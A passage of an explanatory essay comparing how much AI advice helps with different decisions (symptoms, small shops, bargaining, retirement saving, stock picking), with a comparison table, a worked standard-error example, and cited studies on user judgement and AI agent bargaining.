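In Kenya the weaker businesses did worse with AI advice, but among Mezzi's customers the least diversified investors gained most. The results probably differ because some answers depend more than others on facts that only the user has. Almost any long-term saver can do reasonably well with a cheap, diversified fund, so a vague question is enough to get useful advice. But if someone with a headache leaves out one symptom, they can be told to rest when they need emergency care. A shopkeeper's best move can't be looked up either, because it may depend on the neighbourhood, the competition and the price of electricity.

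Users are also poor judges of the advice they get. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors rating answers to patients' questions clearly separated the better models from the worse, while ten laypeople rated all the models favourably. Laypeople also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when doctors rated them more accurate and complete. Ten people are a small sample, but the same weakness appeared among the British participants who chose between diagnoses and the Anthropic employees who could not tell which model had served them better.

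The table compares investing with the other decisions. Buying a fund for retirement and picking shares have separate rows because they differ so much.

| Decision | Is there a known good answer? | Does the user soon find out if the advice was good? | Does one person's gain cost someone else? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging symptoms | Often, once a doctor has the facts | Sometimes, but many illnesses pass anyway | Rarely |
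| Running a small shop | Not in general | Often within months, from sales | Partly, if customers leave a rival |
| Bargaining over a price | No, but other prices are a guide | Rarely | Yes, though both sides can gain from the deal |
| Saving for retirement | Yes, a cheap diversified fund | No, but its fees are known in advance | No |
| Picking shares to beat the market | No | Only after many years | Yes |

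### Why investing differs

A shopkeeper can learn from a bad decision much faster than an investor. Suppose a shop's daily takings typically vary by 20% around their average. If the owner cuts prices and compares the 60 days before with the 60 days after, the standard error of the difference is about

20% × √(2 ÷ 60) = 3.7%

so a fall of 10% would usually stand out, unless something else changed at the same time. An investor's modest advantage over a benchmark could take decades to confirm. Meanwhile bad advice can make money for years, and overconfident traders are slow to learn even from their losses. The Kenyan study followed owners for only two months, so it cannot show whether those who had cut prices later raised them again.

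Competition also limits what better AI can do for investors. By contrast, if chatbots helped every patient recognise an emergency, one person's correct decision would not make another's worse. Bargaining is partly competitive. In Project Deal's mixed markets, Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers, compared with $18.63 in deals between two Opus agents. If everyone had the better model, much of this advantage would disappear, but people would still benefit from selling a bike they no longer rode to someone who wanted one.

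Trading shares to beat the market offers much less of this shared benefit because, by Sharpe's arithmetic, one trader's gain relative to the market is another's loss. But investors don't have to try to beat the market, since they can buy an index fund, while a patient with chest pain still has to decide whether to call an ambulance.
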